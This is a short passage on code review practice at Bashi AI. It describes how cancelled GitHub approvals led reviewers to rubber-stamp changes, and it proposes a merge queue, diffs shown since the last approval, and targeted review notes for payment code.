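Strict rules about the head revision can lead reviewers to approve changes without looking at them. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the revision had changed, and in 29 of those cases the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. Reviewers then had to approve work they had already reviewed, and one engineer said this took almost no effort. A reviewer who gets used to re-approving without looking may do the same when the new commit contains something important.

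GitHub's merge queue could prevent some of these repeat approvals. It tests each change together with the latest main branch before merging, so nobody has to update the pull request first. Bashi AI has prepared its tests for the queue but hasn't switched it on. The pipeline could also show the reviewer only what has changed since their last approval, so they can easily tell a new line of code from a routine update.

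Notes can become just as empty if the shop requires one for every change. It could instead require them only for payments and other code where a fault is hard to undo. Each month, someone could pick a few notes and repeat the checks they describe. For pull request 812, that means simulating a late response from the payment provider and counting the charges.
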